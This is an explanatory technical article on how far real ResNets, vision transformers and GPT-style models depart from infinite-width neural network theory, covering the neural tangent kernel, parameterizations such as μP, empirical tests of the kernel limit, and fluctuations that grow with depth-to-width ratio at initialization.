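# Finite width in neural network training: how far ResNets, vision transformers and GPT-style models depart from infinite-width theory

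## Width, infinite-width limits and what a finite-size correction is

A neural network is a function built from layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before it, applies a fixed nonlinear function to that sum and passes the result on. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a loss, a measure of the network's error on a set of examples. The width of a layer, n, is the number of units in it.

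Much of the mathematical theory of deep learning concerns networks of infinite width, although all real networks have finite width. Theorists take a network of width n and work out what its behaviour approaches as n grows without bound while most other things are held fixed. This limiting behaviour is called the infinite-width limit. The difference between a real network and its limit is the finite-size correction, which is usually a power of 1/n or of a ratio such as L/n, where L is the depth (the number of layers).

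The ideal gas law likewise comes from a limit of infinitely many particles and still describes a finite volume of air. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) draw this comparison in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They call the belief behind it the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a numerical solution on a grid approximates a continuous equation. They concede that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. They say a finite-size effect would refute it if the effect had a general benefit that nothing else could supply.

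### What counts as width

In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers, the width n is the number of units in a hidden layer. A ResNet is an image network whose layers slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces one map of responses, called a channel, and the width is the number of channels. The filter size and pixel grid stay fixed as n grows.

Transformers have several widths. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and a GPT-style model cuts text into tokens. Both keep one vector of size D, the embedding dimension, for each patch or token, and every block reads from these vectors and adds to them. Each block contains a small MLP with M hidden units, the hidden width, and several attention heads, which compare tokens through short "key" and "query" vectors. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*,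 count D, M and the size of the keys and queries all as widths.

A transformer has several widths, and it matters which of them a theorem takes to infinity. The smallest GPT-2 model has embedding dimension D = 768, feedforward width M = 3,072 and attention heads of size 64. An error of 1/√n is 1.8% at n = 3,072 and 12.5% at n = 64.

### A wide layer is an average

The smallest useful example has one hidden layer of n units and one output:

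f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(hᵢ(x)), with hᵢ(x) = (1/√d) wᵢ·x

Here x is an input of d numbers and φ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Every weight aᵢ and every entry of wᵢ starts as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

Before training, f(x) is a sum of n independent random terms divided by √n, so by the central limit theorem its outputs on any finite set of inputs are jointly normal at large n, with covariance K(x, z) = E[φ(h(x)) φ(h(z))]. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. Radford Neal proved the result for one hidden layer in 1994, and Jaehoon Lee and colleagues extended it to deep networks in 2018.

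Training needs a second kernel (a kernel is a function that assigns a number to each pair of inputs). Suppose the weights follow the gradient of the squared error in very small steps. By the chain rule the output at any input x then moves according to

dfₜ(x)/dt = − Σ_α Θₜ(x, x_α) · (fₜ(x_α) − y_α)

where the sum runs over the S training examples x_α with their targets y_α, and

Θ(x, z) = Σ_θ (∂f(x)/∂θ) · (∂f(z)/∂θ)

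with θ running over all the weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced Θ under that name, NTK for short. It measures how far a training step that corrects the output at z also moves the output at x. The equation is exact for any width. The trouble is that Θ depends on the weights, so it is random at the start and changes as training goes on.

For the two-layer network the derivatives are easy to take. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, give the result, which in the present notation is

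Θ(x, z) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ φ(hᵢ(x)) φ(hᵢ(z)) + aᵢ² φ′(hᵢ(x)) φ′(hᵢ(z)) · (x·z)/d ]

Θ is an average of n brackets, one per hidden unit. At the start of training, the brackets are independent draws from the same distribution, so by the law of large numbers Θ converges to a fixed value Θ_∞ as n grows.

If one bracket has variance σ², the average of n of them has standard deviation σ/√n. Ignoring the constant σ, the random fluctuation is 10% at width n = 100 and 1% at n = 10,000.

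The constant is not always close to 1. For ReLU units, when an input scaled so that x·x = d is compared with itself, the bracket is h² + a² if h is positive and zero otherwise, where h and a are both standard normal. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 3, so the fluctuation is 1.73/√n, or 17% at width 100.

The fluctuation averages to zero over random starts, so in this network Θ itself has no mean shift before training. Quantities that depend on Θ through a curve do have one. Write Θ = Θ_∞ + δ and expand any smooth function g:

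E[g(Θ)] = g(Θ_∞) + ½ g″(Θ_∞) · σ²/n + …

The first-order term drops out because δ has mean zero, so the remaining correction is of order 1/n. With a single training example and a kernel that stays at its initial value, the error decays as exp(−Θt), and its average over random initializations is exp(−t) · (1 + 3t²/2n). At t = 1 the correction is 1.5% for n = 100 and 0.015% for n = 10,000. At t = 3 it is 13.5% for n = 100. Even in this toy case, the correction depends on training time as well as width.

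Real training adds to the 1/n term because the kernel moves while the network learns. In this set-up, Bahri and colleagues find that it moves by order 1/n on average. In deeper networks each layer applies nonlinear functions to the noisy averages of the layer below, so the errors build up with depth.

Finite-width error consists of variance over initializations, which disappears when one averages the outputs of many networks with different random starts, and narrow-width bias, which remains after averaging. Both usually contribute to squared-error test loss at order 1/n, where n is the width. The variance enters as the square of a 1/√n fluctuation, and the bias enters as a 1/n shift multiplied by whatever error the infinite network still makes. The gap in test loss between finite and infinite networks should therefore shrink like 1/n, even though any single network's outputs differ from the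 limit by about 1/√n.

### The kernel limit

Jacot and colleagues proved that the NTK of a fully connected network of any fixed depth converges at the start of training to a deterministic kernel as the widths go to infinity. This kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. They also proved that, in the same limit, the kernel stays constant over any fixed stretch of training in which the total size of the error signal stays bounded.

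With Θ constant, the training equation for squared error is linear and has a closed solution. On the training examples

fₜ = y + exp(−Θ_∞ t) · (f₀ − y)

so each eigenvector of the kernel matrix is a pattern of errors that decays at its own rate, set by its eigenvalue. Nothing about the trained network remains unknown once Θ_∞ and the random starting function are known, which is why so much theory lives in this limit.

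A network can fit its data while its kernel stays fixed because tiny changes in many hidden units add up to an order-one change in the output. Each of the n hidden units changes by about 1/√n, and that change is multiplied by another 1/√n in the output. The gradient aligns the n contributions so that they add instead of cancelling, which gives a total of about n · (1/√n) · (1/√n) = 1.

A network is in the kernel regime, also called lazy training, when its NTK barely changes during training. The network then acts like a linear model with fixed features. This requires a learning rate below a threshold, which Bahri and colleagues put at 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the NTK at the start of training. Somewhat above this threshold, training can still converge, but the kernel changes by an amount that does not vanish as width grows.

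### Parameterization, and the limit in which features move

All of this depends on the choice of the factor 1/√n in front of the output, not just on width. A parameterization is the rule that says how initial weights, multipliers and learning rates change with width. Two parameterizations can agree exactly at n = 64 and differ as the network grows. Atanasov and colleagues show this with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. Widening the network from 64 channels raised the test loss under one parameterization and lowered it under the other.

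A short calculation, which they also give, shows where the two behaviours come from. Multiply the output by a constant α. The NTK is a product of two gradients, so it grows by α², and the learning rate must shrink by 1/α² if the output is to learn at the same speed. A hidden unit's movement is proportional to the learning rate times the gradient that reaches it:

change in hᵢ ~ (1/α²) · (α/√n) = 1/(α√n)

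With α = 1 the hidden units move by an amount of order 1/√n, so they stop moving in the infinite-width limit, whereas with α = 1/√n they move by an order-one amount at every width. In *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks*, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023) check the cases in between and find that shrinking the output by any power of n weaker than 1/√n still gives kernel behaviour in the limit.

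Feature learning is change in the hidden representations that does not vanish as width grows. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied every parameterization that gives each layer a multiplier and an initial variance that are powers of the width n, with one learning rate for the whole network that is also a power of n. Some of these parameterizations diverge as n grows, and others leave the output at its initial value. Yang and Hu proved that each of the rest either learns features in the infinite-width limit or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof assumes tanh or a smoothed ReLU, and they expect the result to hold for other nonlinearities, though it can fail for linear networks.

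The table gives the four most important rules for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses a small batch of B examples. It shows only powers of n, leaving out constants and factors of d.

| Rule | Multiplier on input, hidden, output weights | Initial variance of input, hidden, output weights | Learning rate | Movement of last hidden layer | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (SP) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1/n, 1/n | 1/n | 1/√n | kernel |
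| NTK | 1, 1/√n, 1/√n | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/√n | kernel |
| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | 1, none, 1/n | 1, none, 1 | n | 1 | feature learning |
| Maximal update (μP) | √n, 1, 1/√n | 1/n, 1/n, 1/n | 1 | 1 | feature learning |

The mean-field and μP rows are equivalent for one hidden layer, although they look different. One can move a power of n from a layer's multiplier to its initial weights and adjust the learning rate to match without changing the network's outputs at any point in training. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) restates the result that, up to such changes, μP is the only rule in the family under which feature learning is both stable and maximal, meaning that every layer keeps learning at a rate that does not depend on width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the kernel and μP limits to general architectures and to adaptive optimizers such as Adam. The exponents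 in the table are for SGD and do not carry over to Adam unchanged.

Standard parameterization (SP), the default in most software, uses an initial variance of one over the number of inputs to the layer (the "fan-in") and a single learning rate for all layers. Yang and Hu show that if the learning rate stays constant as the width n grows, the outputs blow up. A learning rate of order 1/n prevents this and leads to the kernel regime. These results describe the infinite-width limit. An SP network of ordinary width does learn features, as Yang and Hu stress, so it is a mistake to call a real network lazy just because it uses SP. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* also ties SP's failure to squared-error loss, whereas classifiers and language models mostly train with cross-entropy.

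The counting argument also holds in μP. The units of a wide layer still behave like nearly independent copies of one another throughout training, so averages over them fluctuate by about 1/√n. They now fluctuate around a kernel that changes with the data during training and rarely has a closed formula. In every feature-learning limit of this family, the output is exactly zero before training, so a Gaussian process with order-one random outputs describes the starting function only in the kernel limits.

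### What stays fixed while width grows

To define an infinite-width limit, one must say what happens to everything else as the width n goes to infinity. Jacot and colleagues keep the depth, the dataset and the training time fixed. Yang and Hu fix the number of training steps T and the input dimension d, and use a batch size of one. Pehlevan and Bordelon fix the number of training examples and warn that letting it grow with width might change their results. Such theorems therefore describe networks whose depth, dataset size, number of training steps, input dimension and batch size are all small relative to n.

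The table below compares two illustrative runs. One is an 18-layer ResNet with 512 channels in its last stage, trained for 200 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 images in batches of 128. The other is a 32-layer GPT-style model with D = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, trained for one pass over 2 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million. For the language model, S and B are measured in tokens and d is the vocabulary size.

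| Ratio | How it enters | ResNet run | GPT-style run |
|---|---|---|---|
| L/n | each layer adds its own 1/n error | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| S/n | more examples ask more of the same n units | 98 | 490 million |
| T/n | small changes to the kernel accumulate over steps | 150 | 120 |
| B/n | a batch of B examples changes a weight matrix in at most B directions | 0.25 | 980 |
| d/n | the limit treats the inputs as few compared with the units | 6 | 8 |

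Only L/n is small in both columns. Where a ratio is large, the theorem no longer guarantees its prediction, but the prediction may still be accurate. Raw counts are also a crude measure, because similar images and neighbouring tokens repeat much of the same information. Still, the table shows that the common practice of treating a network with n = 4,096 as infinite for practical purposes, just because 1/n is small, is unjustified.

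When two quantities grow together, the result can depend on their ratio, so there is no single infinite-width limit to compare with. Simon and colleagues list data/width, data/input dimension, data/parameters and width/depth among the ratios that theorists now hold fixed as both quantities go to infinity. They think such joint limits are probably necessary for language models, where using compute most efficiently means increasing the training data in proportion to the number of parameters. For a network of width n and depth L, the number of parameters grows roughly as L·n². Under that rule, the ratio of data to width, S/n, grows as L·n, so larger models are further from the fixed-data limit. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that S/n may organize finite-width learning better than the distinction between lazy and feature-learning networks does.

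This suggests an order of work for applying an infinite-width theorem to a particular network. The first step is to decide which limit the network's parameterization and training could put it near, since a correction to the wrong limit is useless. The second is to estimate the correction on paper, starting with depth and width at initialization, then adding the effect of training as a series in 1/n and allowing for the number of examples and the input dimension. The third is to train the same network at several widths to test the estimate, find out why the narrow versions do worse and, in a transformer, identify which of the several widths is responsible. Learning-rate rules need a separate check in long runs, where T/n is largest. It is safe to rely on hyperparameter transfer, which means tuning the learning rate and similar settings on a small network and reusing them on a large one, only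 after these checks.

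## Deciding which infinite-width limit to compare a network with

The first choice is between the kernel limit and a feature-learning limit such as that of μP. The parameterization determines which limit a network would approach as its width grows, but a ResNet parameterized to approach the kernel limit can still be far from it at 512 channels. Only experiments can measure how far, and several groups ran them on image networks between 2020 and 2023.

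### Tests of the kernel limit on practical networks

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues compared finite networks with their infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10. They used a fully connected network with 3 layers of width 2,048 and two convolutional networks, each with 8 layers of 512 channels. Before the output layer, the "flattened" convolutional network turned its final feature maps into one vector, while the "pooled" one averaged each channel over the whole image. In the base case, they trained with squared error and a small constant learning rate, the conditions under which kernel theory is most likely to be accurate.

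The infinite-width kernels had higher test accuracy than the finite fully connected and flattened networks, but lower accuracy than the pooled network. Averaging an ensemble of fully connected networks with different random initializations closed their gap with the kernel. The fully connected network therefore differed from its limit mainly by variance over initializations, and the kernel limit was a good guide to its accuracy. Ensembles of pooled networks were clearly more accurate than the best kernel, and the pooled network had a large narrow-width bias that improved its accuracy.

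Common training practices widened the differences. A larger learning rate raised the accuracy of the fully connected and pooled networks by about 1 percentage point in SP and 2 in the NTK parameterization. It raised the flattened network's accuracy by 5 points in SP. Combining weight decay (a penalty on large weights) with early stopping raised the flattened network's accuracy by 10 to 15 points, enough to outperform its kernel.

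Accuracy alone is a poor test of whether a network behaves like its kernel. Lee and colleagues raised the pooled NTK's accuracy from a previously published 77.6% to 83.2% by preprocessing the images to remove correlations between pixels. This brought the kernel within 1 to 2 points of the finite network, but it did not move the network's training any closer to the lazy regime.

A limit can also lose a property altogether, as the flattened network shows. When an image shifts, the responses of a convolutional layer shift with it, but in the kernel limit of this architecture that symmetry has no effect on the output. Lee and colleagues shifted the test images and found that a wide flattened network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one. A narrow flattened network trained with weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly, which no small correction to the kernel limit would have predicted.

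None of these networks had residual connections, normalization or attention. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) studied ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained it normally up to some epoch (one pass over the data), then replaced it with its first-order expansion in the weights and continued training. The NTK stays fixed after the switch, so the final error shows how good the kernel was at that point.

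Switching after 3 to 4 epochs gave at most a third of the error from freezing the kernel at initialization. Switching after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs essentially matched full training. The kernel changed very fast in the first few epochs, then at a slower, steady speed. This happened even with a constant learning rate, so learning-rate drops did not cause the slowdown.

The kernel limit assumes both large width and a small learning rate, so the early failure could come from violating either assumption. To separate the two, Fort and colleagues repeated the second phase of training at a very low learning rate without freezing the kernel. The network still outperformed the frozen kernel when the switch came in the first few epochs, but the two matched when it came later. A small learning rate is therefore not enough to make the kernel description accurate early in training at this width.

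The kernel's error also depends on the amount of data. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured how fast test error falls as the number of training examples S grows. They found settings in which finite networks have significantly better scaling exponents than their NTKs at initialization, whether the NTKs are computed at finite or infinite width. If, for example, a network's test loss falls as S^(−0.4) and its kernel's as S^(−0.3), the ratio of the kernel's loss to the network's grows by a factor of 1.26 with every tenfold increase in data and doubles over a thousandfold increase. A comparison on a small dataset can therefore understate the kernel's relative error on a large one.

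Vyas and colleagues also tried kernels from a network pretrained on a fixed number of examples, but these did not match the finite network's performance either. They found that the NTK keeps changing through most of training, which fits the steady drift that Fort and colleagues saw in ResNets.

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, asked whether kernel theory is a useful guide to practice. They worked mainly in the NTK parameterization, so the kernel limit should have been a suitable comparison for their networks.

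A network trained on a sequence of tasks usually gets worse at the early ones. Kernel theory suggests that a wide network should forget less because its weights barely move. Wenger and colleagues confirmed this for a two-layer network on rotated handwritten digits, where forgetting fell and the relative change in the weights approached zero as width grew. They then trained 10-layer WideResNets (ResNets with extra channels) on tasks drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Wider networks forgot less only when training stopped early, mainly because they had learned less. When the networks were trained to high accuracy, greater width no longer reduced forgetting, and the weights still moved a lot at widths beyond those in practical use.

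The second test was a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's reward. The NeuralUCB algorithm adds a bonus for uncertain actions, and kernel theory gives a formula for its size. For a 3-layer network, the formula soon gave a bonus so large that the algorithm did almost nothing but explore. On standard benchmarks, the algorithm was often no better than choosing at random. Widening the network from 100 to 1,024 units made no visible difference, and a small constant bonus worked best.

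### How much width the proofs require

The theorems' conditions make these failures less surprising. The 1/√n estimate of the NTK's error at initialization, where n is the width, omits factors that depend on depth and data. Wenger and colleagues cite one proof that needs n to grow as L⁶, where L is the depth, and another that needs n to grow exponentially in L. If the constant in the L⁶ condition were 1, an 18-layer network would need 34 million units per layer. Most such proofs also need n to exceed some power of the number of training examples, S. A later result relaxes this to n ≈ S by stopping training early, but that still means 50,000 units per layer for CIFAR-10.

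Wenger and colleagues measured whether networks meet a condition used to prove that natural gradient descent, a method that corrects each step for curvature, converges fast. The condition is sufficient but may be far stricter than necessary. It requires the network's gradients to stay nearly constant over the region that training might visit, and a ratio that measures their change must not exceed 1/2. For one hidden layer and only 16 training examples, the ratio was still above 1/2 at a width of 10 million. The known bound on the change shrinks only as n^(−1/6), where n is the width, so halving the bound takes 64 times the width. For a 10-layer WideResNet on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the ratio was many orders of magnitude too large, and adding images increased it.

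For transformers the requirements are steeper still. Yang (2025), in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, derives scaling laws for multi-layer transformers by assuming that they train in the kernel regime. In the present notation, the theorem requires the hidden width M of each block to be at least of order

S³ ℓ⁵ exp(cD) / (ω⁶ λ⁶ δ³ L²)

where ℓ is the number of tokens in a sequence, D is the embedding dimension, c is a small positive constant, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the rescaled initial kernel matrices, δ is the allowed probability of failure and ω is a multiplier on each block's output.

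Yang takes the L² in the denominator to mean that deeper networks need less width. But the theorem also sets ω to be of order 1/(L ℓ² D^2.5), up to logarithms. Substituting this gives

S³ ℓ¹⁷ D¹⁵ L⁴ exp(cD) / (λ⁶ δ³)

so with λ held fixed the required width increases with depth, as L⁴.

The exponential factor matters most. With c = 0.01, a value chosen only for illustration, and D = 4,096, exp(cD) alone is about 6 × 10¹⁷, while a GPT-style model with that embedding dimension typically has M = 4D, or 16,384. Scaling a transformer up in the usual way, by increasing D and M together, takes it further from this guarantee, because doubling both only doubles the left side of the condition while the right side grows exponentially with D.

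Such a theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a real transformer is in the kernel regime, though none of this proves that the transformer is outside it.

### A crossover at width 500 to 1,000

One study does find kernel-like behaviour at modest widths. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected networks with three and four layers on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 20 random starts for each setting. They tracked two properties of the NTK on 128 test images. The first, the trace ratio, is the change in the sum of the kernel's diagonal entries during training, divided by that sum's initial value. It goes to zero in the kernel limit. The second, the effective rank, is roughly the number of independent directions in which the kernel lets the network learn.

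The effective rank grew as a power law in the width n for narrow networks, then levelled off. In most cases the trace ratio began to fall at about the same width, as n^(−0.8) for three layers and n^(−0.7) for four. Nikolaou and colleagues interpret this as the transition from feature learning to kernel behaviour, which they place near n = 500 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and near n = 1,000 for CIFAR-10. A single crossover width is a simplification, most clearly for the three-layer network on CIFAR-10, where the rank levelled off well before the trace ratio fell.

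The paper also notes that the feedforward layers of Mistral-7B have 14,336 units, and those of the Gemma models 18,432 to 73,728. These widths are weak evidence that large language models are in the kernel regime. The paper says its own widths do not carry over directly to transformers, and each network in its width experiments trained on only 100 images. The ratio of training examples to width, S/n, was therefore 0.2 at the crossover for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, compared with hundreds of millions for a language model that sees trillions of tokens. If the crossover width grew in proportion to S, which is a guess, it would be 500,000 units for the full CIFAR-10 training set.

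These networks also used a standard initialization that leads to the kernel limit, and the crossover should not occur in μP. Still, the study shows that a network of ordinary width can become nearly lazy when trained on very little data.

Its other finding is that test loss fell with an exponent near 0.5 both when the width grew and when the dataset grew, even though the effective rank rose in the first case and fell in the second. Similar exponents are therefore weak evidence that two systems work in the same way. This limits how much the Pythia language models support Yang's scaling law, which gives a compute exponent of 1/7, or 0.143, compared with 0.120 from a fit to those models.

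### Where a kernel description works

The kernel limit described some of the networks above: fully connected ones with small learning rates once their outputs were averaged, a wide two-layer network on simple images, and networks with very few training examples. Its most useful application is probably fine-tuning, where a network starts from pretrained weights and trains briefly on a new task. The relevant kernel is the NTK at the pretrained weights. It already contains learned features, and the kernel description assumes only that it changes little during fine-tuning.

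Fort and colleagues' experiment gives some support for this, since a kernel frozen after the first few epochs described further training well as long as the learning rate was low. For language models, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues extended NTK theory to pretrained starting points in 2023. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) describes the main assumption of that work, which is that the pretrained network's gradient on the new task goes to zero as width grows. Roughly, pretraining must already have almost solved the task, so that the weights need to change very little. A task phrased as ordinary text prediction could plausibly meet this condition, but a task that needs a new output layer with random weights is less likely to.

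Sun and Raskutti drop the assumption and allow a new random output layer. They prove that during fine-tuning the kernel of an attention network changes by at most order 1/√D, and that the error of the linear approximation is of the same order, up to logarithmic factors. A serious limitation is that their proof relies on the pretrained weights being within a distance of order 1/√n of their random starting point, which would mean that pretraining itself was lazy. The experiments on ResNets make that hard to believe for a model trained at normal learning rates.

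Their experiments on the language model GPT-Neo-1.3B do not depend on the proof. They computed the kernel at the pretrained weights from 100 examples of each task and measured how fast its eigenvalues decay. Theory predicts that tasks with faster decay need fewer training examples. For three classification tasks, the decay exponents were 0.62 (Amazon reviews), 0.55 (detecting paraphrases) and 0.51 (textual entailment), and the fine-tuned models learned them in that order, fastest first. The prediction also held for three regression tasks. Both orderings would be right by chance one time in 36. This is encouraging, but the tasks also differ in difficulty and label noise, and a correct ranking does not show that the kernel stayed fixed.

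Results that hold for regression with any fixed kernel also apply to a kernel description of fine-tuning, but results that use the formula for Θ_∞, the kernel of a randomly initialized infinite network, do not. The pretrained kernel has no such formula and must be computed from the actual weights.

### Finding out which limit a network is approaching

The remaining option is to measure the network in question. A workable procedure is:

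1. Fix the parameterization, data, batch size and stopping rule, and choose about 100 test inputs as a probe.
2. At the start and at several later points, record the hidden activations h on the probe and, if affordable, the NTK matrix Θ.
3. Compute the relative feature change ‖hₜ − h₀‖/‖h₀‖, the trace ratio, and the kernel distance that Fort and colleagues used, 1 − Tr(Θ₀Θₜ)/(‖Θ₀‖·‖Θₜ‖), where ‖Θ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.
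4. Repeat at two and four times the width, changing the learning rate as the parameterization prescribes, with several random starts at each width.
5. Compare the trend with the table below.

The table shows what each doubling of width should do, assuming that hidden units start at order-one size and the width is already large.

| Measurement | Approaching the kernel limit | Approaching a feature-learning limit |
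|---|---|---|
| Typical change of one hidden unit | × 0.71 | unchanged |
| Norm of the whole layer's change | unchanged | × 1.41 |
| Relative feature change | × 0.71 | unchanged |
| Relative change in the NTK | × 0.5 | unchanged |
| Kernel distance, when small | × 0.25 | unchanged |

Real networks approach these factors slowly. The exponents that Nikolaou and colleagues measured imply that each doubling of width multiplies the trace ratio by 0.57 or 0.62, rather than 0.5. For large models, the feature change is the practical choice because storing the gradients of one output at 128 inputs takes about 670 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

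If the relative measures fall steadily as width increases, the kernel limit is the right comparison, and their size at the network's actual width shows how far the network is from that limit. A network whose features still change by 50% is a poor match for kernel theory even if the measures are falling. If the measures level off, the network should be compared with a feature-learning limit, and the useful check is whether networks of different widths agree with one another.

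The test can mislead in several ways. The kernel distance makes changes look small because it grows with the square of the change. A distance of 0.02 corresponds to a relative change of about 20% in the kernel's direction. The distance is also unaffected by changes in the kernel's overall size, and the trace ratio does not detect a kernel that rotates without growing, so it is worth computing both. Almost any network looks lazy with too little training, as the WideResNets on sequential tasks did, or with a small subset of the data. The result applies only to the parameterization used in the test.

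The absolute change in a layer's activations can also mislead, because it need not vanish in the kernel limit. If each of n units moves by 1/√n, the norm of the layer's change is of order one at every width. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) trained a two-layer ReLU network on text in the NTK parameterization. At width 10,000, no single unit in the last hidden layer moved by more than about 0.10 on average over inputs, yet the layer as a whole moved by 4.9. They argue from such results that the "lazy" label is too simple, but the kernel limit also predicts a total change that does not vanish.

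The change between widths is more informative. At width 30,000, the largest single-unit change was 0.14 and the layer's change was 10.6. If the network were approaching the kernel limit, tripling the width should have reduced the first by a factor of about 1.7 and left the second unchanged, but both increased. The network looks lazy at either width because its units move little, but the comparison gives no sign that it gets lazier as width grows.

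## Estimating the correction at initialization from depth and width

Measuring how a network changes with width requires training it several times. A first estimate of its distance from the infinite-width limit takes almost no compute, because an untrained network's weights are independent random numbers and the size of its fluctuations depends mainly on its depth L and layer width n. The estimate also applies to the hidden layers under μP, which start at the same scale as in SP.

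### Why small random factors multiply

Take a plain ReLU network whose initial weights have variance 2/n. The 2 makes up for the half of the signal that the ReLU discards. Define the size of the signal in layer ℓ as

q_ℓ = (2/n) Σᵢ φ(hᵢ)²

Each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of these activations with fresh normal weights, so its input is normal with mean zero and variance q_ℓ. Write that input as √q_ℓ · gᵢ, where gᵢ is standard normal. Scaling the input of a ReLU scales its output by the same factor, so q_ℓ comes out of the sum:

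q_{ℓ+1} = q_ℓ · X, with X = (1/n) Σᵢ 2φ(gᵢ)²

X is an average of n independent terms. Each term is zero half the time and has mean 1 and variance 5, so X has mean 1 and variance 5/n. At width 500, X is typically within 10% of 1.

One such factor does little harm, but the signal after L layers contains L of them, and no later layer corrects an error from an earlier one. The factors are independent, so their second moments multiply:

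E[q_L²] / E[q_L]² = Π (1 + 5/n_ℓ) ≈ exp(5 Σ 1/n_ℓ)

The exponent is 5L/n when all layers have the same width. Otherwise, the narrowest layers dominate the sum Σ 1/n_ℓ. A single layer of 10 units adds 0.1 to it, as much as fifty layers of 500 units.

The logarithm of the signal size q_L is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is approximately normal, with mean −5L/(2n) and variance 5L/n, and q_L is approximately log-normal. Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, study the limit where depth and width go to infinity together at a fixed ratio. The output vector then behaves like a vector of independent normal variables multiplied by exp(G/2), where G is a single normal variable whose variance depends on L/n. In the usual infinite-width limit, G is zero.

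| L/n | Standard deviation of q_L, relative to its mean | Median of q_L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7% | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1,214% | 0.08 |

The mean of q_L is 1 in every row. At L/n = 1, a few networks with very large signals keep the mean at 1, while the typical network passes on only 8% of the signal. An average over random initializations can therefore match infinite-width theory exactly even when almost no individual network does.

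The outputs are also not independent, because they all share the same G. Li and colleagues give the correlation between the squares of two outputs as (e^v − 1)/(3e^v − 1), where v is the variance of G. For a plain network this is about 0.16 at L/n = 0.1 and approaches 1/3 as L/n grows. Infinite-width theory predicts a Gaussian process with independent outputs, for which the correlation would be zero.

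### The NTK before training

For training, the fluctuations of the NTK matter more than those of the signal. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out their size for fully connected ReLU networks with one output and biases that start at zero. At a single input x, the average over random starts is

E[Θ(x, x)] = L · (1/2 + ‖x‖²/d)

at every width. The second moment satisfies

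E[Θ(x, x)²] / E[Θ(x, x)]² ≃ exp(5L/n) · (1 + O(L/n²))

with Σ 1/n_ℓ in place of L/n when the widths differ. If depth and width grow together, the NTK therefore stays random however large the network becomes. It does not stay frozen in training either, since Hanin and Nica show that the average first update can also be of the same order as the kernel when the input dimension grows too.

The sign ≃ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors that do not depend on L or n, so the theorem fixes the exponent 5 but not the kernel's spread as a percentage. The paper's introduction claims that the standard deviation is at least as large as the mean whenever L/n stays away from zero, which is too strong for small ratios.

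A first-order calculation supplies the missing number. Leaving out the biases, Θ(x, x) is a sum of L terms, one per weight matrix. Each term is the size of the signal entering the matrix times the squared gradient arriving from the output side. Suppose a fraction p of the matrices lie above a given hidden layer. That layer's random factor for the signal enters those terms, and its factor for the gradient enters the other 1 − p. Both factors have variance 5/n, and their covariance is 1/n because the same units are active in both directions. Adding up the layers gives

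relative variance of Θ(x, x) ≈ (L/n) ∫₀¹ [5p² + 5(1−p)² + 2p(1−p)] dp = (11/3) · L/n

At L/n = 0.01 the NTK varies by about 19% from one random start to the next, and at L/n = 0.1 by about 61%. The approximation is good only while L/n is small.

With more than one hidden layer, the mean of the NTK can shift as well. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026) calculate that shift layer by layer in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, using the diagrams particle physicists use to keep track of terms in an expansion. Five diagrams contribute to the first-order shift in each new layer. Two carry forward the shifts from the layer below, and three account for that layer's fluctuations.

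For ReLU and any other nonlinearity that scales its output with its input, they prove that the mean of Θ(x, x) has no finite-width correction, but the mean of Θ(x, z) for two different inputs does. The difference makes sense because Θ(x, x) depends on signal sizes, whose averages each layer preserves, whereas Θ(x, z) also depends on the angle between two signals through a curved function. Simulations of four-layer ReLU networks with 5 million random initializations agree with both results. With GeLU, a smoothed ReLU common in transformers, both means have finite-width corrections.

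Guillen and colleagues also compared their first-order formulas with averages over 100,000 random four-layer GeLU networks and found close agreement at widths of about 20 and above. Four layers of width 20 give L/n = 0.2, so if this ratio sets the accuracy, a 50-layer network would need a width of about 250 for the formulas to be as accurate. The agreement is also for the mean kernel, and the kernel of any one network of width 20 can be far from that mean.

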